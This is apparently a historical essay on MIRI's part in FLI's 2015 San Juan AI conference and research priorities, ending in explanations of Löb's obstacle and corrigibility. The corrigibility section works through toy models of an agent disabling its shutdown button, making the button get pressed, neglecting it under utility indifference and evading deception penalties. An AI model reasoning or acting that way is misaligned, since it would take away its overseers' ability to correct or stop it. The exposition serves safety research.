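# MIRI at the 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference, in FLI's research priorities and in its first grant round

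## The San Juan conference and MIRI's part in it

"The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" was a private conference on artificial intelligence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, philosophers and people who studied the risks of advanced AI. The conference led to an open letter, a document of research priorities and a grant programme. Five of the guests worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did mathematical research on keeping smarter-than-human AI in line with human interests. How much MIRI shaped the results depends on whether influence means having its papers cited, its research problems taken up or its wider agenda adopted.

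### MIRI and FLI at the end of 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and writer, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it took its present name in 2013. It worked on what people now call alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, estimated in MIRI's July 2015 *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had worked on the problem full-time a year earlier. Even in July 2015, he put MIRI's own research team at three. MIRI wrote a series of overview papers on its technical agenda for San Juan, so its people arrived with a written list of open problems.

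FLI was less than a year old. Its founders were the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistician Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. San Juan was its first conference, according to FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

The timing of the conference was partly due to *Superintelligence*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published in the summer of 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than any human might pursue goals that its makers did not intend and could not correct. According to Soares, such questions had no place in mainstream discussion of AI's effects on society before the book came out. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and attended the conference, gave a more practical reason in *The Future of Artificial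 Intelligence* (2015). He pointed to deep learning and other statistical methods, which had brought sudden progress in speech, vision and self-driving cars. Questions about jobs, legal liability and weapons therefore no longer seemed remote. FLI's stated aim, to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, was broad enough to cover both concerns.

### Format and programme

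The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme. Saturday morning opened with a review talk on each of four themes. Ryan Calo spoke on AI and the law, Erik Brynjolfsson on AI and economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, on the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session: economics on Saturday afternoon, human-level AI on Sunday morning, the "intelligence explosion" on Sunday afternoon, and law and ethics on Monday morning. The organisers left more than two hours free after lunch on Saturday and Sunday for breakout discussions on the beach.

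FLI admitted no press and applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The usual rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI's version required the speaker's permission to share a talk or statement outside the conference.

Tallinn, FLI and the Cambridge centre, which Tallinn had also co-founded, provided the money and organisational support. According to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), Tallinn also gave money to MIRI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. That a MIRI donor helped pay for the conference may help explain why MIRI had a place there. We can infer little from this about what MIRI did there, since he supported several other organisations in the same field.

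### Who came from MIRI, and in what role

The participant list has nearly eighty names, including five from MIRI and at least ten from Google, counting its subsidiary DeepMind. The five from MIRI are Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director; Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the mathematics of alignment; Katja Grace, who studied rates of algorithmic progress and past responses to technological threats; and Yudkowsky. The caption to the group photograph names all of them except Fallenstein.

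None of the five sat on the scientific organising committee, and no one from MIRI gave any of the seventeen listed talks. The committee's eleven members were Brynjolfsson, Russell, Tegmark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, the computer scientists Francesca Rossi, Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan, and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

MIRI's one formal role came on Sunday from four to seven in the afternoon, in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version improves it again, and the system soon leaves human ability far behind. Four people spoke:

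- Nick Bostrom
- Bart Selman
- Jaan Tallinn
- Elon Musk, of SpaceX and Tesla

The programme lists Legg, Shanahan, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, and Yudkowsky as panellists. Under the conference's standard format, panellists who had not given a talk made brief introductory remarks before a general discussion, so Yudkowsky had at most a few minutes of prepared remarks, plus any time he spoke in the discussion. The programme's wording is "panelists include", which does not rule out another MIRI panellist during the four days, though it lists none.

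MIRI's vocabulary had a firmer place in the session than its staff did. The organisers' questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible, feasible or likely. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a machine designed to have beneficial goals, and his conference biography described a role in founding research on it. The organisers also told Sunday morning's speakers to leave the question of whether machines would have goals, and all questions of ethics, for the afternoon. They thus assigned MIRI's main subject to the session with Yudkowsky on its panel.

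Two other guests had worked with the institute. Michael Vassar had been executive director of the Singularity Institute. János Kramár had been a visiting fellow there for part of the summer of 2010, and in 2014 he had run two MIRIx workshops, local meetings on MIRI's research problems, in Boston. By January 2015 Kramár worked for FLI and was one of the conference's seven local organisers. No one with a MIRI background had a larger role in running the conference.

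MIRI also had an older tie to DeepMind. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies, that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, the investor whose firm became DeepMind's first major backer in 2010. MIRI's people were known to the committee, though none of them belonged to it.

### The open letter

The letter called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and referred readers to the longer priorities document for examples. FLI published both in January. Signatories included leading researchers from universities and industry, and Galef's newsletter listed coverage by the BBC, the Financial Times, Wired and a dozen other outlets. Later that month, Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

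Accounts of how the letter came about differ slightly in emphasis. Soares wrote that the consensus at the conference "resulted in" it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the letter followed the conference, and that the priorities document was the conference's result. An Oxford participant's entry on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) describes the letter as "circulated at the conference". If that is right, at least a draft existed before the conference ended, and the conference served partly to win agreement to it. These accounts do not show whether anyone had written the letter before the guests arrived.

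The letter could attract wide support because signatories only had to agree that research on making AI dependable and beneficial was worth doing now. In an essay explaining the letter, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that human-level AI was at least decades away "according to most experts and surveys", and possibly centuries. People who held that view could sign alongside people who, like Yudkowsky, thought the problem was urgent.

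### Two judgements from inside MIRI

Soares had arrived expecting to field objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead, Soares wrote in July 2015, there was "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. Soares called the conference the turning point of the year and predicted that some would come to see it as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment.

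This report is more credible because it is first-hand, was written only six months later, and describes the opposite of what its author had expected. But I wouldn't rely on it too heavily, because the post appeared the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser and included an appeal for money to hire researchers. The consensus it describes was also among invited guests, few of whom had reason to dispute that many challenges lie ahead. The enthusiasm did come with some change in behaviour, however. By July, Russell and Selman, both members of the organising committee, had become research advisors to MIRI.

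In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), the writer Sam Harris recalled that he and Yudkowsky had first met at the San Juan conference and that it was the first such discussion of AI safety he knew of.

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky spoke bitterly about a 2015 conference on the looming risk of AI disaster, which Musk attended. He recalled a hope at the time that powerful people had at last noticed the problem. Instead, he said, the conference led to OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, and this was "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He did not name the conference, but the year, the subject and Musk's attendance all fit San Juan, and no other meeting on record fits as well.

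Yudkowsky objected to OpenAI's openness. He thought its founders saw the danger as a secretive elite getting hold of AI, and so proposed to share the technology widely. But if nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, sharing it only increases the number of people who can build an unsafe one. Yudkowsky also suggested that Musk favored "openness" to stop his friends from calling him a Luddite.

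The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Soares was judging how AI researchers responded, before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky was judging what the richest guest did next, with eight years of hindsight and a much darker view of humanity's chances. Unlike Yudkowsky, FLI welcomed OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), a post from that December, called it "exciting" to see OpenAI launch.

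### The claimed link to OpenAI

Some facts do favour Yudkowsky's claim. OpenAI launched in December 2015, eleven months after San Juan. Two of its founders had been there: Musk, and Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, whom FLI's December post described as OpenAI's leader. But Sam Altman, who proposed the laboratory, is missing from both the participant list and the photograph caption, as is another co-founder, Greg Brockman. (The list alone would prove little, since Harris is missing from it too and yet sits in the front row of the photograph.)

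Three accounts of OpenAI's founding do not include the San Juan conference among the events that led to it. Musk (2024), in the *Complaint* that opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in a San Francisco court, begins in 2012, when Hassabis warned him about the dangers of AI during a visit to SpaceX. In his telling, he argued in 2013 with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "specist" for favouring humans over intelligent machines. At the end of that year Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried and failed to buy DeepMind before Google could. Musk then held dinners on how to counter Google and promote AI safety, met President Obama, and in 2015 found an ally in Altman. Hao (2025), in *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, also starts with Hassabis and Page and continues to a private dinner that Altman hosted in the summer of 2015. Metz and colleagues place that dinner at the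 Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley and say that it led to OpenAI.

Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, when his dispute with OpenAI reached a federal jury in Oakland. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk traced the company's whole history to Page's insult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the same version and added, from evidence filed before the trial, that Musk and Altman came together in 2015 because they wanted to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, which concerned OpenAI's shift toward profit and not the origin of the idea for the company.

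The date of Page's insult is uncertain. Musk's complaint and Hao both put the quarrel in 2013, while Metz and colleagues put it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If the later date is right, the quarrel came too late to prompt the plan for a new AI project, because Altman had already written to Musk about one on May 25, 2015. His message is quoted in HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme*, a reprint of another of Musk's complaints. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI under a nonprofit. Musk replied the same evening that this was probably worth a conversation, and in June he agreed to Altman's outline of the plan.

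That exchange is the best evidence on motive, because it dates from the time and neither man was then writing for a court. It points to rivalry with Google, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation is that Musk was trying to placate friends. Musk's later accounts don't mention San Juan, but this is weaker evidence, because he was suing Altman over promises Altman had made, and a conference that Altman apparently did not attend would have added nothing to the case.

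The claim that OpenAI "came out of that conference" is too strong for the evidence here. Musk's alarm about AI and the contest with Google over DeepMind both predated the meeting, and the proposal came months later from someone who was probably not there. San Juan may still have contributed by putting Musk and Sutskever in the same place or by strengthening Musk's conviction that the matter was urgent. The evidence better supports a longer link from MIRI to OpenAI through DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and losing DeepMind to Google led Musk to look for a rival to it.

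### What remains unknown

FLI's confidentiality rule covers most of the evidence that would settle these questions. Slides accompany thirteen of the seventeen listed talks, but not those by Calo, Hassabis, the law professor David Vladeck or Musk, so there is no public text of what Musk said about an intelligence explosion. There is also no public text showing what Yudkowsky said on the panel that followed, or whether Legg or Shanahan disagreed. Soares reported a consensus without saying who had to be persuaded or whether MIRI's papers had helped.

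The beach sessions are a larger gap in the published record. Musk and Nosek, who had bid unsuccessfully for DeepMind, attended the conference with its three founders and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. The record does not show whether they discussed who should control advanced AI, or whether Musk and Sutskever talked at all.

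## How the research priorities document used MIRI's agenda

In *February 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) told MIRI's supporters that the open letter "cites several MIRI papers". The letter has no reference list; the citations are in the longer priorities document that FLI attached to it. The MIRI papers that document cites are the overview of MIRI's technical agenda and the six papers that support it, all in the part about long-term research. In that part, the drafters adopted several open problems from MIRI but not its argument for putting them first.

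### Dates and authors

MIRI prepared the overview, by Soares and Fallenstein, for the conference and released it ten days beforehand, on December 23, 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists the supporting papers, on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and value learning. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported the open letter on January 11, 2015, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*. The surviving text of the priorities document has the line "Last updated January 23, 2015" under its title.

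That text is Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. A footnote refers to an "initial version", so at least one earlier text existed. The bibliography entry for a website on probabilistic numerics has the access date November 27, 2014, almost four weeks before MIRI released its overview. The date may have been copied from another bibliography, so it doesn't prove that drafting had begun by then. If it had, the drafters either added MIRI's papers late or had seen them before publication.

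The same footnote names Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark as the drafters of the initial version, and credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah, an AI researcher at the software company Cambridge Semantics, with "major input". The drafters thank seventeen people by name for feedback, and Muehlhauser is the only MIRI employee among them. The other contributor with a link to MIRI is Kramár, the former visiting fellow who organised MIRIx workshops in Boston.

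Dewey, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), also had a connection to MIRI. FHI's website lists him among those at a MIRIx workshop that FHI and MIRI held to develop a technical agenda for AI safety. Bostrom, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student, also attended. It is unclear whether the workshop came before or after Dewey worked on the priorities document. Oxford's own records give him a large share of the credit for that document. The Oxford Martin School lists it under his name alone, as Dewey (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. FHI (2015) has an entry for an unnamed "Organizer / technical agenda author" of the San Juan conference. The "technical agenda" there is FLI's priorities document, which the entry links to, not MIRI's agenda.

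### How the document is organised

The short-term part covers the economic effects of AI, law and ethics, and computer science research on making AI robust. The long-term part concerns systems that might learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Both parts sort their technical work under the same four headings, and the drafters explain each with a definition. Three also have a question that an engineer might ask:

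- **Verification:** proving that a system has certain formal properties. "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity:** ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do things nobody wanted. "Did I build the right system?"
- **Security:** preventing deliberate manipulation by people without authority over the system.
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control once the system is running. "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

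The distinction between verification and validity helps explain where the document cites MIRI's papers. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is correct, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The drafters use an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible will empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. It meets its requirement, but its designers should have specified a clean floor.

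The first two questions in this scheme come from software engineering, where they have long been paired. Little of the scheme comes from MIRI, whose overview starts from three different challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct it.

### Where the seven papers appear

| MIRI paper | Heading | Research the passage proposes |
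|---|---|---|
| Vingean Reflection | Verification | Verifying systems that modify or improve themselves |
| Toward Idealized Decision Theory | Validity | Allowing for correlations between an AI's behaviour and that of its environment or other agents |
| Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models | Validity | How an agent should reason when it is part of the environment it reasons about |
| Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty | Validity | Handling uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs |
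| The Value Learning Problem | Validity | Giving powerful systems values that match people's |
| Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests (the overview) | Validity and control | The same problem of values; also work on an intelligence explosion |
| Corrigibility | Control | Systems that do not resist shutdown or repurposing |

None of the seven MIRI works appears under security or anywhere in the short-term part. They make up about 7% of the document's 95 references, but 18% of the 39 works cited in the long-term part.

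The total depends slightly on which papers are treated as MIRI's. An eighth reference, on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate, has Fallenstein and Yudkowsky among its six authors, but its lead author, Patrick LaVictoire, joined MIRI only two months later. Including MIRI's research associates would add three papers by Bill Hibbard, for a total of eleven.

Soares wrote for MIRI in July that the document cites MIRI's past work "extensively". That is fair for the long-term part. "Past work" is less apt, since six of the seven MIRI works cited were technical reports it had published itself in 2014, and the seventh was a paper for a January 2015 workshop. The drafters cited MIRI's new agenda in full but none of the papers from its first decade.

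### Citation, problem or agenda

Drafters may cite a paper only to support a sentence or point to related work. They can also borrow the paper's statement of a problem, so that little of the passage would remain if the borrowed material were removed. Adopting an agenda goes further, because it means accepting the agenda's reasons for working on its problems before others.

The research priorities document borrows most clearly from MIRI in its passage on corrigibility. It uses MIRI's term "corrigible systems" for systems that do not try to avoid being switched off or altered. It calls work on the subject "tractable and useful" and repeats the suggestion that a suitable utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, might produce such a system. The only source for both the term and the suggestion is MIRI's paper, which Stuart Armstrong of FHI co-wrote. The document cites Bostrom and the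 AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the reason corrigibility is needed, which is that a system with almost any task has grounds to avoid interruption.

The drafters again took a problem from MIRI's agenda in the section on verification. A powerful formal system cannot establish the reliability of another system like itself in the obvious way, which is an obstacle for any AI that must check its own successor. The drafters cite MIRI's paper on this and a preprint by the mathematician Nik Weaver, and add that nobody yet knows whether the obstacle can be overcome.

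The passage on values cites only MIRI's two papers for the problem that "aligning" a powerful system's values with ours by writing out our preferences may be too hard. The approaches it then describes come from outside MIRI. Its main example is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they act, and for this it cites a 1998 paper by Russell and a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell. For other ways of specifying goals indirectly, it refers readers to Bostrom's book.

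The document cites MIRI's papers on decision theory, world-models and logical uncertainty in one sentence, which lists example topics in "the foundations of reasoning and decision". It is harder to judge how much this sentence owes to MIRI. Three of its four topics match MIRI papers, which is unlikely to be chance. But the other topic, which is listed first, is decision-making with limited computing power "à la Horvitz and Russell", a subject on which Eric Horvitz had published in 1987. Each of the three MIRI papers is also cited alongside other work. The decision theory paper is the last of five references on correlated behaviour, after work by the game theorists Moshe Tennenholtz, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass. The choice of topics looks like MIRI's, but on correlated behaviour the drafters did little more than cite MIRI.

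The research priorities document names MIRI once in its running text, at the end of the part on long-term research. The passage first quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still favoured more research. It then suggests that such research "could extend or critique existing approaches" begun by groups such as MIRI. Only this passage discusses MIRI's agenda as a whole.

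The two texts also give different reasons for doing the work. MIRI's overview opens by saying that, "barring catastrophe", it "seems clear" that AI will one day match or exceed human intelligence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark claim only that the probability is not negligible, and compare a modest research budget to home insurance. Soares (2015), *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post that FLI ran in March, says the agenda's problems "must be solved" before anyone can build reliably aligned systems smarter than humans. The priorities document says only that solving the problems in the foundations of reasoning "may" make such systems more predictable. The drafters say three times that their examples are not exhaustive, and they do not rank them. By the strictest of the three tests, the priorities document did not adopt MIRI's agenda.

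Bostrom's book and one of his articles receive nine citations in total, the same number as MIRI's seven papers, so MIRI was not the leading source on long-term risk either. The long-term security section relies on Bostrom and on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had written about confining a dangerous AI. But MIRI's influence is hard to separate from that of other sources. The Omohundro talk that the document cites, for example, was given at the 2007 Singularity Summit, which MIRI ran under its old name.

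### The companion survey

FLI also compiled a longer list of possible projects, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, in which MIRI had a larger part than in the priorities document. The survey reuses most of that document and expands it from 12 pages to 34. Future of Life Institute (2016) dates the survey's publication to January 25, 2016, but the text is probably about a year older, since it addresses "potential grantees" and its latest references are from 2015.

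The compilers thank Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda. They also thank a MIRIxOxford workshop, probably the one that Dewey attended, for "analyzing and expanding" the agenda, and Muehlhauser for a list of strategic research projects. Grace, Soares and Yudkowsky are listed among those who gave feedback, so four of the five MIRI guests at San Juan contributed to the survey. About twenty of its 137 references have an author who worked at MIRI or its forerunner. That is roughly twice the share in the priorities document, even using the count of eight there.

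The biggest addition from MIRI is a section on whether an AI would keep its goals while improving itself. The section presents stable goals as a prerequisite for "friendly AI", citing a 2001 work by Yudkowsky, and sets out six research topics, three of which include a reference to a MIRI paper for a fuller account. The survey also says much more about decision theory than the priorities document's phrase about correlations. It states that the standard theory is not stable under reflection, meaning that an agent using it might choose to replace it, and raises the question of which theory would be stable.

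MIRI's influence also extends to subjects on which the priorities document does not cite it. In the survey's section on security, the compilers propose repeating the "AI box experiment", in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Yudkowsky devised the experiment, but the survey does not credit him. A new chapter on forecasting cites Grace's study of six areas of computing, which found that better algorithms had contributed nearly as much to progress as better hardware.

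One changed sentence brings the survey closer to MIRI's argument. The priorities document says that solving foundational problems may make capable systems more predictable, whereas the survey warns that building a powerful AI without understanding those problems risks "the collapse of shaky foundations". MIRI's overview similarly argues that it is not enough for a system to seem to work, and that its makers need a theory of why they can trust it. The survey came closer than any other FLI text to adopting the agenda, but it is also a list of suggestions, and its compilers expected to find some of the questions less useful than others.

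### The later versions

The priorities document became a journal article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year. A preprint with the same title followed in February 2016 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Both cite the same seven MIRI papers in the same places and keep the sentence that names MIRI.

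The preprint's numbered list is ten references shorter than January's. The authors still cite three of those works in the text, now by name and year, so only seven were dropped, and MIRI wrote none of them. In January, the phrase on logical uncertainty cited both MIRI's paper and the probabilistic numerics website, but the preprint cites only MIRI's paper. The authors also cut a passage on Bayesian quadrature, a method from the same field as the website, together with its two references. They seem to have been removing probabilistic numerics from the article rather than giving MIRI more prominence.

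The conclusion, by contrast, lost a phrase that MIRI had used. The January text ends with the hope that AI will remain robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests". A month earlier, MIRI had defined that phrase as its term for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, though the wording is ordinary enough that the match may be a coincidence. In the article and the preprint, Russell and colleagues replaced this ending with a defence against the charge that their research agenda was "anti-AI".

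## The MIRI problems named in the document

The priorities document mentions MIRI's six problems too briefly for a newcomer to tell why anyone found them hard. The drafters borrowed most directly from MIRI on Vingean reflection and corrigibility, and a short piece of mathematics shows the central difficulty in each.

### Vingean reflection

An AI that designs a more capable successor cannot check the design by working out everything the successor will do. If it could, it would already be as capable as the successor. MIRI called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, the novelist who sat on the San Juan panel with Yudkowsky. Vingean reflection is reasoning about such a successor in general terms, without predicting each action. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contrasts a military drone with an AI acting as a general. Existing methods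 might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general would have to run a whole war, with far more room for strategies nobody expected.

MIRI studied the problem using hypothetical agents that act on formal proofs. Its *New report* (2015) concedes that real agents would probably not work this way, but calls proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

A parent agent might perform an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. If it is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, the parent knows that the successor will do an action A only after proving "A is safe". To conclude that A is safe, the parent also needs to know that if "A is safe" is provable in T, then A is safe, and it needs this for every action the successor might take. To cover the general case, T would have to prove, for every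 sentence S, that if S is provable in T, then S is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It covers systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In the version that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives, if T proves "if S is provable, then S", then T proves S. The trouble follows quickly:

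1. Suppose T proves "if S is provable, then S" for every sentence S.
2. One such sentence is "0 = 1", so T proves "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.
4. T is therefore inconsistent, so a consistent system cannot assert the principle for every S.

Löb's theorem is itself surprising, because its premise seems to give no evidence for S. The proof uses a sentence P that refers to itself. By a technique of Kurt Gödel's, T can express a P that it proves equivalent to "if P is provable, then S". Assume also that T proves "if S is provable, then S". Then:

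1. T proves that if P is provable, so is "if P is provable, then S", because the two are equivalent.
2. T proves that if P is provable, then "P is provable" is provable too, because T can check its own proofs.
3. Together these give "if P is provable, then S is provable".
4. By the assumption, T can go from "S is provable" to S. So T proves "if P is provable, then S".
5. That sentence is equivalent to P, so T has now proved P.
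6. T can check this proof, so it proves "P is provable".
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves S.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three ordinary rules about provability combined with self-referential sentences. The rules are hard to give up because they amount to a system being able to follow its own reasoning.

A system can therefore show that its proofs of a statement can be trusted only if it has already proved that statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes self-trust as impossible for a proof system "except when it already knows the answer". This exception doesn't help the parent agent, which would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe.

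There are ways around the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates, but they have drawbacks. The parent can use a stronger system than its successor, but then each generation is weaker than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions forbidding the second agent to act, which reduces it to a theorem-proving assistant. It also describes two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

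Some of those routes have faults of their own. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a "procrastination paradox". Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but can do it on any day. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it, and the button is never pressed.

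### Corrigibility

Programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal correctly at the first attempt, so they need to be able to stop a system and change it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) look for an agent with no incentive to resist either. Besides letting its programmers shut it down, a corrigible agent does not deceive them, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

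A small example shows why an agent might resist shutdown. The agent scores 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. Its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and disabling the button lowers the agent's score by 1. If it complies, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. The agent resists because it scores nothing when switched off, and the example doesn't assume that it fears death or wants power. It would disable the button for any penalty below 5.

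The natural remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. The table gives the agent's expected score for three reward sizes, and adds a third option in which the agent gives up 1 point to make sure someone presses the button.

| Payment on shutdown | Comply | Disable the button | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

With a reward of 10 for being shut down, the agent gets the same whether or not it keeps running, so any resources it used to influence the button would be wasted. A reward of 20 gives it a new and possibly worse motive, to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers would press it.

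A fixed payment would not stay right for long. If the agent won a lottery, it would expect more from running than from shutting down, and would again have reason to resist. Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford co-author of the paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the payment as the agent's prospects change. In the version that the paper analyses, the agent pursues a normal goal U_N if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown goal U_S plus a correction f if somebody does. For an earlier action a, the correction is

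f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E means the expected value. Whatever the agent does beforehand, it then expects the same score in both cases.

But giving the agent the same expected utility whether or not the button is pressed also leaves it with no reason to keep the button working. Suppose upkeep lowers its utility by 0.01. The agent then expects 9.99 with upkeep and 10 without it, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it lets the button fail. The shutdown goal could include a penalty of 1,000 for a machine that will not stop, but this would change nothing, because the penalty lowers E[U_S] by 1,000 and the correction rises by the same amount. In the paper's example, an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make those machines obey a shutdown command.

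The correction has another flaw. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Heads is then the only outcome without a press, so the formula calculates the correction from heads alone, and the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. It behaves as though pressing the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

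"Corrigibility" also argues that penalties for deception would not work, since the agent would still gain by finding a way to influence its programmers that the definition of "deception" missed. The paper compares this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. No proposal it examines meets all its requirements, and two of the requirements conflict. The agent should preserve its shutdown behaviour and otherwise pursue its normal goal, but any effort it spends on preserving that behaviour is unavailable for the goal. Telling it to put preserving the shutdown button above everything else would not resolve the conflict, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

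### The other four problems

Three of the remaining problems concern the foundations of reasoning and decision-making. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* suggests studying such topics together because they "appear deeply linked".

Correlation between agents' decisions causes trouble when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the opponent's move as fixed. Defecting then scores 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects, so both copies defect and get 1. But identical programs in identical positions make the same move, so the scores of 5 and 0 were never possible, and both copies would have got 3 by cooperating. Turning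 this into a general rule is hard. Soares and Fallenstein ask what follows if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the agent's move only 98% of the time.

The usual theory of learning places the learner outside its environment, which it observes through a narrow channel, so the theory does not fit agents that are part of the world they model. For example, if a computer forecasts the electricity use of the building that powers it, a longer calculation changes the figure it is trying to predict. MIRI wanted a definition of good prediction for a reasoner in this position. It also wanted to know how an agent could keep its goal when its picture of the world changes, for instance when a system built to produce diamond, defined in terms of atoms, adopts quantum physics.

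Logical uncertainty arises even when a reasoner has all the relevant facts. If nobody has computed a particular digit of pi, a sensible person would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 1/10. Ordinary probability theory instead requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, because the definition of pi settles the digit. This treats the reasoner as having already finished every calculation. The same difficulty arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where a program that evaluates what would happen if it cooperated may be evaluating something that its own code makes logically impossible.

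Value learning is the problem of getting a system to acquire the goals that people intend. If its training examples label happy people as good and needless suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things should look happy. A powerful system that learned this rule might fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. Greater intelligence would not correct the mistake, since a system can understand what its makers meant and still have no motive to pursue it. Soares and Fallenstein propose that the system should notice what its examples leave ambiguous and ask its operators about it.

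### The case for working on theory first

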